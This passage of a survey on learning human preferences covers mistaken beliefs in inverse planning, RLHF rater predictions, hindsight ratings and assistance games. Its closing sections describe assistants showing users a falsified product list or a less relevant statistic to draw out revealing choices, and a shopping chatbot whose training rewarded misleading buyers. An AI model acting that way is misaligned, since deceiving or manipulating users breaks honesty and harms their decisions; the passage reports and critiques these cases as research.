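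Players landed significantly more often with this help and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The method had therefore captured something useful about what players were trying to do, but the researchers had no independent measure of players' beliefs to compare it with. A player who knows exactly how fast the spacecraft falls but can't react in time would also seem to be playing as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues note that people may understand the real dynamics and still plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. The difference may not matter for helping someone land, but an observer who wanted to correct a player's beliefs would need to know whether those beliefs were wrong.

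The method also assumes that beliefs stay the same throughout. This is reasonable for someone who has practised with a difficult system for a while, but not for a beginner. If Hana finds out halfway through that the gate opens, no single belief will explain all her walks.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also proposes a way to account for people's mistakes, by learning the link between behaviour and rewards from examples. Researchers then do not have to specify in advance what kind of mistake people make, but they need examples in which they already know the reward.

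*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with people who overlook some features of a task while showing a robot how to do it. The robot asks for more demonstrations and directs the person's attention to those features. The researchers then fit one set of rewards to both rounds but let the person's attention differ between them, so that ignoring a feature in the first round isn't strong evidence that the person doesn't care about it. They assume that people pay close attention to whatever the robot mentions and little to anything else. They could test this assumption with reminders like those in Conlon's experiment.

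### Walkers who do not understand part of a maze

The observer can sometimes learn beliefs and rewards together without knowing the goals, if only a few beliefs are plausible and the mazes differ in the right way. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, tested this with mazes containing large blue blocks, some of which had light blue "notches" that a walker could pass through. Each simulated walker either understood this or treated every block as solid, and preferred either a pink or a yellow goal. The four resulting types of walker each walked through three mazes.

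The difficult case was a walker who preferred the pink goal but did not understand notches. In two of the mazes, the only way to reach the pink goal was through a notch, so this walker went to the yellow one. A model that estimated only rewards confidently inferred that the walker preferred yellow. A second model, which also estimated whether the walker understood notches, correctly inferred a preference for pink.

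The third maze made this possible because the walker could reach the pink goal without using a notch and went to it. A preference for yellow can't easily explain that choice, while a preference for pink combined with ignorance of notches explains all three walks. If the walker had needed a notch to reach the pink goal in every maze, the second model could not have distinguished this walker from one who preferred yellow and also did not understand notches.

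Rane and colleagues then showed the walks to 100 people and asked them what each walker preferred and whether the walker knew about the notches. In the difficult case, 70 percent correctly said that the walker preferred pink, compared with 98 or 99 percent in the other three. Their judgments of preference correlated more closely with the model that included understanding (0.97) than with the model that didn't (0.76). Both correlations come from only four cases, and the instructions had told participants that a goal might seem inaccessible to someone who was not paying attention to notches. The study therefore shows that people can account for another person's ignorance when told it is possible, but not that they usually consider it without being told.

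The second model had a similar advantage, because the researchers gave it the two possible levels of understanding. A real observer may not know which feature a person has failed to notice. Rane and colleagues give the example of people who don't apply for financial support because they don't know they qualify. An observer who never considers this explanation will infer that they don't want the money, no matter how many decisions the observer records.

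### Why close decisions reveal more than clear ones

An observer who can't redesign a task can still choose which decisions to study. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that decisions made under uncertainty reveal how people weigh one kind of mistake against another, which is almost impossible to learn from decisions where the right choice is clear. For example, nobody would quarantine a traveller who tested negative for a dangerous disease on a perfectly accurate test. But people might disagree about quarantining a traveller with some symptoms and no test result, because they weigh public health and personal freedom differently.

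Their main example is an emergency doctor who treats a patient for a heart attack whenever the probability of one is at least c. If treating a real heart attack does a units of good and treating a healthy patient does b units of harm, then c = b/(a + b). Doctors with the same values as patients A and B would have c = 0.5 and c = 0.2 respectively, so we can tell them apart only by their decisions about patients whose probability of a heart attack is between 20 and 50 percent.

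To estimate c, the observer finds the point at which the doctor's decisions switch. The estimate will be within ε of the truth if the sample includes at least one patient just below c and one just above it, each within ε. Write p_c for how densely cases are packed around c, so that a share p_c × ε of all patients falls in each of these two narrow bands. The chance that m patients all miss one band is at most e^(−m × p_c × ε). Allowing for both bands, the observer can keep the overall chance of failure below δ by recording

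m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

decisions. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Suppose the observer wants to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. If patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1 and the observer needs ln(40)/0.05 ≈ 74 decisions. If cases near c are a tenth as common, the observer needs 738. If the doctor is always certain whether the patient is having a heart attack, p_c is zero and no number of decisions is enough.

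An observer who could choose the cases would need far fewer. The first patient could have a 50 percent risk, and the next a 25 or 75 percent risk, depending on the doctor's decision. Four such cases narrow c to a range 0.0625 wide, and the midpoint of that range is within about 0.03 of the true value. Amin and Singh use the same search in their gambles. In a hospital the cases would have to be hypothetical, and Laidlaw and Russell warn that people may respond differently to a described risk than to one they have experienced.

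Doctors also don't always use all the evidence. A doctor in a hurry might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, the formula still holds, with each patient's risk based on those two measurements alone. If the observer doesn't know which evidence the doctor uses, they may still be able to find c, but the number of decisions guaranteed to be enough grows with 1/ε². Halving the error then takes about four times as many decisions, instead of twice as many.

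In all these cases, Laidlaw and Russell assume that both the doctor and the observer know the true probabilities. Suppose a doctor with a c of 0.2 believes that every patient's risk is half what it really is. This doctor treats only patients whose true risk is at least 0.4, so the observer estimates c as 0.4 and concludes that the doctor cares 1.5 times as much about the gain as about the harm, when the true ratio is 4. Recording more close decisions would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

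Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating c separately for different groups, such as patients with and without insurance, to check whether a doctor applies the same standard to each. If the doctor underestimates the risk in only one group, the two estimates of c will differ even if the doctor cares equally about both groups. An observer who took that difference as evidence of unequal standards would be making the mistake that Bohren and colleagues found in tests of discrimination. To avoid it, the observer can ask the doctor to estimate the risk for patients near the threshold, or give the doctor a credible risk figure for each patient before the decision.

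## Changing what people see and believe when they judge an AI's behaviour

AI developers often learn what people want by asking them to judge a machine's behaviour instead of watching them act. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a rater sees two examples of behaviour, such as two chatbot answers or two short clips of a robot, and picks the one they think is better. The developers fit a reward function to thousands of these judgements, usually with the logit model, and then train the system to maximise that reward.

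When people rate a clip of an AI system's behaviour, their ratings depend on what they want, what they think will happen after the clip ends, and what they think the system can do. If developers assume the ratings reflect only what raters want, they may train the system to pursue something that raters liked only because they made a wrong prediction.

### Clips that stop before the outcome

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) compares three ways of scoring a clip that stops before the outcome. Its example is a robot looking for treasure on a grid. In a version with numbers, seven squares lie in a row, with the robot in square 2 and the treasure in square 7. The treasure is worth 10 and each step costs 1. In clip A the robot takes one step left, to square 1. In clip B it takes two steps right, to square 4.

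Two raters, Ines and Jack, both want the robot to reach the treasure quickly. Ines knows there is a wall at each end of the row. Jack thinks the row wraps around, so a robot leaving square 1 on the left reappears in square 7.

- *Partial return* is the reward within the clip. It ignores everything after the last frame.
- *Cumulative advantage* measures how good each step was compared with the best step available. For each step, it takes the total reward the rater would expect after that step, if the robot behaved perfectly from then on, and subtracts the total the rater would expect after the best step.
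- *Bootstrapped return* is the reward within the clip plus the reward the rater expects after it ends.

| Score | Ines, clip A | Ines, clip B | Jack, clip A | Jack, clip B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Bootstrapped return | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 |

Partial return predicts that both raters will choose A because it is shorter, but Ines chooses B because it brings the robot closer to the treasure. The other two scores correctly predict that Ines will choose B and Jack will choose A.

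Advantage and bootstrapped return differ in what they lead a developer to infer from Jack's choices. The usual method, based on advantage, assumes that the rater knows how the world works. A developer who knows about the walls, and thinks Jack does too, has to explain why Jack rates a step to the left as best. Someone who knew about the walls would give exactly Jack's scores if there were a single prize, worth 5, in square 1. The developer therefore infers a prize that Jack never wanted, and the trained robot goes left to collect it. With bootstrapped return, the developer estimates the reward r and the expected future reward V separately. V can be high in square 1 without any prize there, and the developer can then discard V and plan with r and the true layout.

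### Telling reward from expected future reward

Separating r from V requires some clips that continue after the robot enters square 1. If every clip were one step long, any clip in which the robot entered square 1 would also end there, so liking the square and expecting a shortcut from it would have the same effect on every verdict.

Longer clips can show whether Jack values square 1 for itself or only wants the shortcut. Suppose the robot goes from square 2 to square 1 and back in one clip, and from square 2 to square 3 and back in another. Both clips take two steps and end in square 2, so what Jack expects to happen next is the same for both and can't affect which he prefers. If he valued square 1 for itself, he would prefer the clip that visits it. Jack is indifferent, which shows that he only wanted the shortcut.

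Comparing clips of different lengths also reveals the penalty for time. If both clips in every pair have the same number of steps, a penalty of 1 per step lowers both scores equally and does not affect the verdict. Comparing a two-step round trip with a still picture of the robot in square 2 reveals the penalty, because both end in the same place but only the round trip takes any steps. In a task that ends at the treasure, a robot trained without this penalty would have no reason to hurry.

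Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works in general under two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the rater's preferences over complete futures, including gambles between them. The second is that the rater imagines every clip continuing according to the same rules, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the complete future it would lead to. The rules cover how the system acts and how the world responds. These rules can be wrong, but under them, how often each state occurs in the long run must not depend on where the clip ended.

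If both axioms hold, some pair of r and V reproduces all the rater's preferences between clips. In any such pair, r correctly represents the rater's preferences over complete futures. The developer doesn't need to know what the rater believed or whether those beliefs were true.

The second axiom fails more easily than the first. It fails if the rater thinks that a robot might fall into a pit and stay there forever, because where the clip ends affects the whole future. It also fails if the clips change the rater's beliefs. Once Jack has watched the robot bump into the left-hand wall, he no longer expects a shortcut, and no single V can fit his judgments from both before and after. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to raters who learn about the world from the clips. A rater who ignores the future altogether also breaks the axiom, but this is harmless because the developer can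 set V to zero everywhere.

The theorem also assumes that raters judge clips by bootstrapped return. If they judge by advantage and have mistaken beliefs, none of the three methods is certain to recover what they want. Marklund and Van Roy did not test this assumption on people. They cite a 2017 experiment in which researchers fitted rewards to raters' verdicts as if only the clip mattered, and the fitted rewards included rewards the raters were anticipating. This suggests that people consider what would happen after the clip ends, but it doesn't show whether bootstrapped return or advantage describes their judgments better.

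The researchers simulated two raters who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One rater thought the grid wrapped around, so it valued all the corners highly. Each comparison showed two clips of length three of the robot moving at random, and the researchers left out pairs with the same ending to make the task harder. The method recovered the same reward function from both raters. It needed about 15,000 comparisons from each to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where the goal is worth 1 and every other square 0.

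Learning took many verdicts for only 25 squares, and it took even more when the researchers multiplied V, the expected future reward, by two, four or eight, because each verdict then depended more on V. Showing only pairs of clips with the same ending sped up learning, most of all when V was large. A developer who can choose the clips should therefore match endings where possible. In a chess game or a conversation with a chatbot, most of what matters comes after the clip, but it is hard to find two clips that end in the same position.

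### What raters think the system can do

Jack was wrong about the world, but a rater can also be wrong about the system. Suppose a self-driving car can overtake a slow driver or stay behind. A rater who thinks a crash is 100 times as bad as the delay will prefer overtaking if they believe the chance of a crash is below 1 percent. If they believe it is 2 percent, they will prefer to wait. A developer who assumes they believe it is 0.5 percent will wrongly conclude that they think a crash is at least 200 times as bad as the delay.

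In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing raters' beliefs about a car changes how they judge its driving. They randomly assigned participants to watch a video of a simulated car either driving well or drifting across lanes and crashing, or to watch no video. Participants then judged 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route for the same length of time, but in one the car drove faster and left less room for error. In one pair, for example, the car overtook a slow vehicle in one clip and stayed behind it in the other.

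People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than people who had seen good driving. The effect was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015). Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. Comparing the two video groups therefore revealed a difference that comparing either one with the no-video group would have missed, much as active control groups do in economics.

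It is less clear that beliefs about the car caused the difference. After people watched a video, the researchers asked them which skills the car should learn and had the language model GPT-4 rate how safe each answer made the car sound. GPT-4 rated the answers more negatively after the crash video. But the video could have made people more cautious by drawing their attention to danger, frightening them or making them want to please the researchers, without changing how likely they thought a crash was.

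The selection of data adds some doubt. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the final analysis used 46 per group. It included only answers that people said they were extremely confident in. They rated their confidence after watching the video, so the video may have affected which answers counted, and random assignment no longer guarantees comparable groups.

Dandekar and colleagues also ask what raters ought to believe. Assuming that the car will drive perfectly can be a mistake, because a rater who does so will prefer a short road along a cliff to a long road inland, and a car that cannot follow the cliff road precisely will go over the edge. Ideally, raters would have an accurate belief about how well the car can drive after training, given the clips available and the limits of the machine.

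They prove a limit on the damage from missing this ideal. Write δ for how far the rater's estimate of the total reward following some action is from the ideal estimate, and γ for the discount on later rewards. Then

return after training ≥ best achievable return − δ / (1 − γ).

If γ is 0.9 and the rater's estimate is off by 2 units (δ = 2), the trained system loses at most 20 units. If the rater is wrong about several actions, δ is the largest error. The proof assumes one-step clips, raters who never choose at random, and a system that learns a separate action for every situation and obeys every verdict. A large neural network does not learn each action separately, so correcting its behaviour in one situation can change it in others.

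In a simulation, the researchers trained a robot that had to avoid cliffs and sometimes moved at random. They varied how often it moved at random and how often the simulated rater thought it did. When half the robot's moves were random, its average return was −7.4 with a rater who knew this and −8.5 with one who expected no random moves. When none were random, the average return was 7.9 with an accurate rater and 3.5 with one who expected half the moves to be random. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness tested. At the other level, where a tenth of the moves were random, the robot did better when the rater expected none.

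### Letting people judge after the consequences

A developer can show a rater what happened next instead of correcting the rater's prediction. With a longer clip, the rater's verdict depends more on reward they have seen and less on reward they imagine.

The change matters most when the system influences the prediction. Someone who has just asked a shopping chatbot for advice doesn't yet know whether the product will suit them, and their expectations depend largely on what the chatbot told them. Training on ratings collected at that moment therefore rewards raising expectations, whether or not the product meets them.

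In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one version of a small language model on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the outcome. During training, a different language model acted as the customer and simulated the outcome of each purchase. The simulation did not depend on what the chatbot had claimed, so the chatbot could not make the outcome look better by exaggerating.

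The researchers then recruited 200 people to try the two chatbots. Each participant received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. Participants decided whether to buy a product and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

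| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |
| Usefulness of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |

In the last row, a purchase that failed the requirement scores −1 and no purchase scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

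One chatbot was far more useful than the other, but only the second ratings showed a difference. Since the researchers had told participants what to want, the fall from 3.74 to 2.65 is good evidence that many participants had been wrong about what they were buying. People who bought nothing learned nothing new, so the average fall among buyers was probably larger. Some of the fall may also have been annoyance at being misled, which is reasonable to include in a rating but isn't a correction of a belief about the television.

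People took part only in this final test. The training used a language model to simulate customer ratings. In simulation, training one model on immediate ratings brought average satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the usefulness of purchases fell to −0.71. Training it with simulated outcomes instead gave a satisfaction of 0.41 and a usefulness of 0.18. When the researchers replaced the simulator with a weaker model, usefulness was still 0.12, so the simulated outcomes did not have to be very accurate to help.

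How much of the future a rater needs to see depends on how quickly later rewards stop mattering. Liang and colleagues show that if a rater sees N steps of consequences, the difference in value between two courses of action is within

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

of the difference over the whole future. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, this limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. Ten steps may therefore not be enough to show which of two answers is better, and some advice, such as which course to study, takes years to prove right or wrong.

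Judging advice by its outcome also makes ratings depend partly on luck. If a chatbot honestly reports that a refurbished television has a 90 percent chance of working, about one buyer in ten will be unhappy even though the advice was good. Luck evens out over many outcomes, but a developer should not assume that one buyer's second rating, given after the outcome, measures the advice better than the first.

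### When the developer's estimates are wrong

These methods are meant to account for what the rater believed or could not see. A developer may also have to estimate things that nobody recorded. Suppose raters prefer tutoring sessions that leave the pupil understanding the subject, but the tutoring system receives only what the pupil types. If its model of pupils treats a cheerful "got it" as a sign of understanding, the developer may infer that raters value cheerfulness.

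Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse how such errors affect the learned reward. In their setting, the learner estimates the probability of each hidden state from what it observes, uses these probabilities to describe each course of behaviour, and fits a reward function to people's comparisons. They prove an upper limit on the error in the learned reward, with three parts:

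error ≲ sampling error + error from wrong estimates + error from regularization.

Regularization is a small adjustment that keeps the calculation stable. Sampling error falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, so collecting four times as many comparisons halves it. More comparisons do not directly reduce the other two parts of the error. With the amount of regularization Zolnouri and Cayci recommend, both parts are roughly proportional to the square root of the average error in the estimated probabilities, so cutting that average error to a quarter roughly halves them.

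Mistakes in the estimates could also build up over a long interaction, because each new estimate starts from the last one. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that these mistakes stay limited if the hidden state changes randomly enough for old ones to fade. The guarantee may not apply if the state hardly changes, as with a pupil's lasting misconception.

Their result is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that extra comparisons never help with wrong estimates. They tested it only on synthetic data. They also assume that raters' verdicts follow the probabilities that a perfect model would calculate, so the errors they analyse are the learner's, and a rater like Jack would add another. But as with the doctor who underestimates every patient's risk, once sampling error is small, a developer gains more from checking the assumed beliefs than from collecting more verdicts.

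### Checking why a verdict changed

Suppose the rater who puts the chance of a crash at 2 percent hears that the car crashes in 0.5 percent of such manoeuvres, and now prefers overtaking. If only the belief has changed, the two verdicts show that the rater considers a crash between 50 and 200 times as bad as the delay. If the rater still prefers to wait, a crash must be more than 200 times as bad. The developer needs to check several things before relying on either conclusion.

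Raters need a figure for the event they are meant to judge. A test record describes how the car drives now, but developers may want verdicts to reflect how it will drive after training. Raters should know which of these to consider, and what the car will do after the clip ends. The developer should ask them for the chance of a crash as a number before and after giving them the information, as economists do in surveys. The question about the car's skills did not do this.

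The information also has to be representative. A genuine video of one crash can still mislead people about a car that crashes once in 200 attempts. Dandekar and colleagues use representativeness to distinguish honest calibration from manipulation, and recommend showing an unfiltered sample of the system's current behaviour. Developers could run an active design by showing every rater the same footage and telling each group the true crash rate of a different version of the car.

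Some pairs of clips can serve as a check on the rest. If two clips end in the same place, require the same skill and differ only in how smoothly the car brakes, the new figure gives the rater no reason to change their verdict. If verdicts on these pairs also change, the information has probably changed something other than the belief.

Ratings before and after an outcome need a similar check. Before revealing whether the television has 8K resolution, the developer can ask buyers how likely they think it is. If it turns out not to have it, buyers who were nearly certain it did should lower their ratings most, and buyers who were certain it didn't should hardly change theirs. If both groups lower their ratings by the same amount, a corrected belief is not the reason.

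## How an assistant can choose what to reveal and learn from the response

A developer who collects ratings usually fixes the questions in advance, but an assistant that works with one person over time can choose each message based on what the person did after the last one. If it gives patient B an accurate figure for the chance of illness, the figure helps B decide, and the assistant can learn from the decision how B weighs the gain against the loss. But the person may most need a different fact from the one that would help the assistant learn most about them.

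### A shared reward and separate views of the world

An *assistance game* is a model in which a human and an AI assistant share one reward function that only the human knows. Early versions assumed that both players could see everything else. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when each player sees only part of the world.

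The game has states, actions and dynamics, like the environments in inverse reinforcement learning, but both players' actions change the state. A parameter θ, which only the human observes, determines the reward. After each step, both players receive an observation whose probability depends on the new state and both players' actions. The assistant can therefore affect what the human sees as well as what happens.

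In the patient's case, the state is illness or health and θ is the ratio a/b. The patient's action is to accept or decline treatment. The assistant can quote a figure, order a test or stay silent. None of these options changes whether the patient is ill.

A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that together earn the highest expected reward. The assistant earns no reward for information itself, so a question is worth asking only if the answer improves later decisions by more than asking reduces the reward. As games get larger, finding the best pair of strategies soon takes more computing time than anyone has, so designers of assistants usually rely on a simpler rule.

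### Picking the most informative case

The simpler rule looks one step ahead. For each true fact or case the assistant could present, it calculates

score = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the response − λ × cost to the person,

and presents the one with the highest score. The number λ converts the person's time and trouble into units of information.

The usual unit of uncertainty is the *bit*. Someone who could be dealing with either of two equally likely patients has one bit of uncertainty, which falls to zero once they know which patient it is. In between, if one patient has probability P, the uncertainty is −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P).

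Suppose an assistant is dealing with either patient A or patient B and considers them equally likely. The patients choose with some randomness, and their odds of accepting treatment equal R, so a patient with R = 4 accepts four times in five. The table shows what the assistant can expect to learn from one treatment decision.

| What the assistant presents | Chance that A accepts | Chance that B accepts | Expected information |
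|---|---|---|---|
| A positive result from the test of known accuracy | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0 bits |
| A case with a known illness rate of 90% | 9/10 | 36/37 | 0.017 bits |
| A case with a known illness rate of 50% | 1/2 | 4/5 | 0.073 bits |
| A case with a known illness rate of 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.082 bits |

The test result doesn't help the assistant tell the patients apart, because it multiplies R by the same number for both. A rate of 90 percent helps little, because both patients nearly always accept. The best rate is one third, where A is as likely to decline as B is to accept. The probability that the patient is B then rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if the patient accepts and falls to 1/3 if the patient declines. Either response reduces the assistant's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.918 bits, a gain of 0.082 bits.

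Each decision provides only a little evidence. An acceptance doubles the odds in favour of B and a refusal halves them. B accepts two times in three, so on average the odds move by a third of a doubling per decision. Evidence of 20 to 1 requires log₂ 20, or about 4.3, doublings, which takes about 13 decisions on average. If the patients always followed R exactly, a single decision at this rate would be enough, so almost all the questions are needed to average out the randomness in their choices.

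Few people face 13 treatment decisions of the same kind, so in practice the assistant would have to describe some hypothetical cases and account for the time they take. Suppose half of people with this patient's history actually have the illness. The patient needs to hear that figure anyway, so presenting it takes no extra time. An invented case with a rate of one third takes two minutes to explain, and the assistant counts each minute of the patient's time as 0.01 bits. With time included, the true figure scores 0.073 and the invented case 0.062, so the assistant should give the true figure first.

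The assistant also has to avoid treating its own behaviour as evidence about the person. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that infers a person's goal from both actions and instructions. It assumes that the person has made a plan for the two of them. If it treated its own actions as part of that plan, then after standing still for a while it would conclude that the person's goal needs no help. To avoid this, it treats its own actions as interventions and updates only on what the person does and says. Similarly, an assistant that chose the one-third case because it separates A from B can learn from the patient's answer, but not from the fact that the case came up.

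### What the assistant needs to know

Measuring information in bits treats every distinction as equally important. An assistant usually has a narrower purpose, such as deciding what to recommend.

Payró and Piermont (2024), in *Modeling the Modeler*, ask how an analyst should choose among experiments that each narrow down a person's utility function. They propose three principles. First, a more informative experiment is at least as good as a less informative one. Second, two experiments that could lead to the same conclusions are equally good, even if they differ in other ways. Third, the value of a conclusion depends only on that conclusion, not on what the experiment would have revealed about a different person. They prove that an analyst who follows these principles, and who judges random mixtures of experiments by their expected value, must act as if each possible conclusion had a value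 and pick the experiment with the highest expected value. One way to set those values is to measure information in bits.

Ranking cases by how much they help the assistant choose a recommendation can reverse the ranking by information. Suppose a patient's a/b is equally likely to be 1, 2, 4 or 8, and the patient chooses without randomness. A case with an illness rate of 1/4 gives 1 bit of information about a/b, because only patients with a/b above 3 accept treatment, which splits the four possibilities evenly. A case with a rate of 1/7 gives 0.81 bits, because it separates only a/b = 8 from the rest. But if the patient's real chance of illness is 1/7 and the assistant only has to recommend for or against treatment, the second case always determines the recommendation. The first does so only when the patient declines, which happens half the time and means a/b is 1 or 2.

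### When the assistant starts out too sure

The rule depends on the assistant's current estimate, and it works badly if that estimate is confidently wrong. An assistant that is 99 percent sure the patient is A expects only 0.003 bits of information from the one-third case, about a twenty-fifth of what it would expect if unsure. If the patient is actually B, the assistant has little reason to ask the question that would expose the mistake.

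Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, address this problem in robots that learn from demonstrations. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee, concentrating on keeping it upright and away from a laptop but paying little attention to how close it comes to other people. The robot then bases its estimate of how much that distance matters on behaviour the person was not controlling. In their earlier *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot asked for new demonstrations of such neglected features. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, it keeps its estimates for the features the person taught well, sets the weight of irrelevant ones close to zero, and resets the neglected ones to complete uncertainty. It then shows the person two possible movements and asks which is better, choosing the pair it expects to learn most from. Because its uncertainty is now concentrated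 on the neglected features, it selects movements that differ in them.

In simulations of two tasks, the learned reward was 13.0 percent better than with the standard method after five questions and 11.3 percent better after ten. The advantage is largest early on, when it saves people the most effort.

The robot can also tell people which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. Twelve people tried four versions of the system, with and without the reset and the explanation. The reset and the explanation each improved the learned reward, and using both improved it more than either alone. The explanation also made answering feel like less work. But the researchers told participants which objectives to pursue, showed them good examples, and gave the system the correct list of neglected features. The study shows that people can convey a preference this way, but it doesn't test whether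 the explanation changes what they want.

Conlon's reminders suggest that naming one feature might draw attention away from the others, at least while someone is answering. A person who looks only at the distance to other people reveals whether more distance is better, but not how much spilled coffee they would accept to get it. This is why, in the simulations with one neglected feature, the learned reward improved at first and then got worse as explained questions accumulated. Some participants noticed the problem and said they were unsure how to weigh the named feature against the others, or preferred to balance the features themselves. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot becomes more certain, but they have not tested how to do this.

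In the earlier study, another twelve people had corrected a robot by guiding it by hand. They rated the physical demand at 31.7, while the people who answered questions rated it at 3.8. The two groups otherwise reported similar workloads. An assistant should not assume that a question takes no effort because the person only has to choose between two options.

### Hiding a fact to ask a question

So far the assistant has chosen which true facts to present. Emmons and colleagues show that it can also have a reason to hide one. They call an action *observation interference* if it gives the human less information than another action that would otherwise have the same effects.

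In their example, someone we'll call Kira has to choose between two machines for a computing job. Some machines are built around graphics processors (GPUs) and others around ordinary processors (CPUs), which come from either AMD or Intel. Kira cares a lot about the type of machine and a little about the manufacturer. The assistant doesn't know either preference, and it will later have to choose between a GPU and a CPU machine for her.

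The two machines available today are both CPU machines, one with an AMD processor and one with an Intel processor. If Kira sees an accurate list, she picks the manufacturer she likes, and the assistant learns nothing about the preference that matters, which is between CPU and GPU machines. If the assistant makes one of the two available machines look like a GPU machine, her choice shows which type she prefers.

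Suppose the right type is worth 10 to her and the right manufacturer is worth 1. With the accurate list, she gets the right manufacturer today, but the assistant later guesses the type correctly only half the time, for an expected total of 1 + 5 = 6. With the altered list, she gets the right manufacturer only half the time today, but the assistant later picks the right type, for an expected total of 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. The altered list's advantage grows with the number of decisions the assistant will make for her.

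The assistant alters the list because this serves Kira's preferences as the game defines them, and it has no goal of its own. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games of this kind, in every optimal pair of strategies, either the assistant interferes or the human does not *act naively*. A human acts naively if, whenever their choice can't affect what happens next in the world, they pick what is best for them at that moment.

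### Why the reason disappears if people can say what they want

Kira could reveal her preference without the assistant altering the list. They might both understand that when the two machines are of the same type, picking the first means "I prefer GPUs" and picking the second means "I prefer CPUs". She would then get the right manufacturer only half the time, but the assistant would know her preferred type. The total would again be 10.5, so altering the list would gain nothing. A human who plays optimally would use her choices to send messages in this way, but hardly anyone would think of using such a code.

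In other settings, signalling through actions is more natural. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a game in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. The robot can see everything except which of two shapes the person wants. The next block has to go at the side for the first shape, but can go at the side or on top for the second. A robot that assumes the person is only building, not signalling, considers a block at the side twice as likely if the person wants the first shape as if they want the second.

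If the robot initially gives the first shape a 25 percent chance, seeing a block at the side raises this only to 40 percent, so it builds the second shape. It also builds the second if the block is on top, so the person can't get the first shape with either placement. But if people who want the second shape always place the block on top, and the robot expects them to, it can immediately infer from a block at the side that the person wants the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of games, the two players can reach such an understanding if each reasons once about how the other will respond.

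Kira could more easily tell the assistant that she prefers GPUs. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the human and the assistant can exchange messages freely, some optimal pair of strategies involves no interference, even if the human acts naively. Messages from the assistant alone are not enough, because Kira has the information that the assistant needs.

Real messages take time, and an assistant that asked about every preference before every decision would be tiresome. But with the numbers above, the altered list means a loss of 0.5 for Kira today, because she may get the wrong manufacturer. If answering one direct question would be a smaller loss to her, the assistant should ask. This limits the case for interference to preferences that people can't easily put into words, or that matter in too many small ways to ask about one at a time. People are often bad at reporting such preferences,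 so some cases for interference remain.

### Honesty and the wish to know

Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's strategy can still form accurate probabilities. If Kira knows that half the GPU labels she sees are false, she gives a machine with that label a 50 percent chance of having a GPU. But if she trusts the list, she ends up believing something false, even though the assistant acted for her benefit.

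The distinction suggests that the assistant could ask more honestly by warning Kira that some lists include an invented machine to help it learn her preferences. If half the labels are real and she prefers GPUs, picking the labelled machine is still worth 5 to her on average, which is more than the 1 she could gain from the right manufacturer. She would therefore make the same choice despite the warning, and the assistant would learn the same thing. Economists do something similar when they ask people to make many decisions and carry out only one, chosen at random.

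Misleading the patients would be harder to excuse. Suppose the assistant knows that a patient's chance of illness is 90 percent. If it tells the patient this, the patient's decision gives it only 0.017 bits of information. If it says only that one third of everyone with these symptoms has the illness, which is true but less relevant, the decision gives it 0.082 bits, nearly five times as much. But patient A would then decline treatment two times in three instead of one time in ten, although at 90 percent the treatment is clearly in A's interest. The assistant can avoid this by first asking what the patient would do if the chance were one third, making clear that the case is hypothetical, and giving the real figure before the patient decides anything. The only drawback is that people may answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones.

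An assistance game counts a person's interest in knowing the truth only if the reward function includes it. The altered list is worth 4.5 more to Kira than the accurate one, so the optimal assistant leaves the list alone if her dislike of being misled outweighs that gain. But only Kira knows how strong that dislike is, too, and an assistant that misled people to find out how they feel about it would already have done the harm. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

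There is also a practical reason for honesty. A patient who finds out that the assistant chose an earlier figure to provoke a revealing answer may not believe the next figure, and the assistant will then calculate the wrong a/b.

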